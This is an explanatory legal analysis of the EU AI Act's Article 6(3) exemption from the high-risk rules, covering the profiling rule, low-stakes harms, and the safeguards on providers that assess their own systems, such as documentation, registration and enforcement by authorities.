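The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of a natural person, such as performance at work, health, reliability or behaviour. The European Commission explains that an evaluation must involve some prediction, assessment or judgement, so grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling. A customs system that assesses a consignment's risk from its route and contents does not profile either, because it evaluates goods rather than a person.

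Recital 53 gives no reason for the rule, but the Council's 2022 wording suggests that the reason is that a profile given to a decision-maker is rarely a minor detail. Decisions about admissions, hiring or benefits usually depend on a judgement about the person, so software that supplies this judgement makes part of the decision.

That is a good reason for a presumption, but a weaker one for a rule without exceptions. A benefits system might predict whether a claimant would rather receive a letter or an email. This prediction may well be profiling, because it evaluates a personal preference, but it has no effect on the benefit. One advantage of the absolute rule is that a provider cannot argue that its profiles are unimportant.

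The profiling rule may also exclude one of the recital's own examples from the exemption. Software that checks whether a teacher has departed from a grading pattern processes data about that teacher's work, and a flag may well amount to a judgement about the teacher's performance or reliability. The European Commission describes a closely similar system that looks for deviations from earlier hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. It concludes that this system performs profiling and therefore cannot be exempt.

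The two examples can be reconciled if the software examines only the decisions. The Commission accepts a system that looks for unusual results in past eligibility checks, as long as nobody intends it to evaluate the staff. A grading tool could likewise flag an essay marked 6 because similar essays received an 8, without evaluating the teacher. But the recital's example concerns a particular teacher's grading pattern, so it is difficult to separate the marks from the person who gave them. A provider that copies the example and relies on it takes a real risk, because the profiling rule is in the article, which prevails over the recital.

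CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe has also criticised the examples in the draft, warning that several could lead to inconsistent application of the Act.

### Harm that is not substantial

Recital 53 gives two grounds on which a listed system may pose no significant risk: it does not materially influence decisions, or it does not harm the protected interests "substantially". The four conditions all concern the first ground, because each describes software that does not affect the substance of a decision. Software that does affect a decision, but one with little at stake, meets none of them.

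An AI system that monitors pressure in a water pipe and shuts it off when the pressure rises is a safety component of the kind listed in point 2 of Annex III. If the pipe runs under an empty field and a burst would only make a puddle, the possible harm is trivial. But the system clearly influences what happens, and it does not fit any of the four conditions.

In the European Commission's view, this provider cannot use the exemption, because the four conditions are exhaustive and there is "no separate or independent assessment" of whether the system poses a significant risk. This is the better reading of Article 6(3), which applies the exemption where "any of the following conditions" is met. The word "including" before the phrase on material influence suggests there are other ways to pose no significant risk, and the recital names one, but a recital cannot add a fifth condition to an article.

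The Commission still considers material influence when it interprets the conditions, so a task that looks procedural can fail a condition if it affects the outcome. A system can therefore lose the exemption by failing the general test in Article 6(3), but passing that test alone is not enough to qualify.

The second ground could still matter for future changes to the exemption. Under Article 6(6), the Commission may add or modify conditions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" of listed systems that pose no significant risk. Evidence about low-stakes systems such as the pipe monitor could support a new condition, if the change did not lower the overall level of protection.

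### The provider as judge of its own system

The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it does, because the exemption frees both the provider and the deployer from the main high-risk duties. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) predicted that the exemption could become "an essential way to avoid the strict obligations". Vague conditions add to the problem. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Act's criteria are often abstract and leave part of the risk assessment to providers and deployers.

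The lawmakers answered this concern with four safeguards. Before putting the system on the market, the provider must document its assessment that the system is not high-risk. According to the European Commission, the document should describe the system's purpose and explain why the system is on the list, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act, can ask for the document, evaluate the system and order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules. They can also fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules.

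Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI developers set to see how to escape AI Act’s tighter regime*, reported controversy in January over a proposal to drop registration for exempt systems. The duty to register appears to have survived the amending Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, because the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 still list it and already use the new application dates. Registration matters because an authority can hardly check a system it doesn't know about. The public database also lets journalists, campaigners and customers see which companies have exempted themselves. However, the Act puts entries for police, migration and border systems in a section that the public cannot see.

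Parliament's 2023 version would have given an authority three months to object to each exemption. That would have caught some errors before they affected anyone, but it would also have sent many notices about simple tools such as document scanners to authorities that member states have been slow to set up. Self-assessment is defensible for such tools but less so for borderline ones, because the checks come only after the system is on the market and a fine is automatic only for circumvention. A provider that made an honest mistake can avoid a fine by correcting it within the period the authority sets.

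The documentation and registration duties also apply only to providers that accept that their system is on the Annex III list. A provider of admissions software could instead argue that sorting files does not "determine access or admission", so its product is not listed. It would then have nothing to document under Article 6(4) or to register, and an authority would have to find the system by other means.
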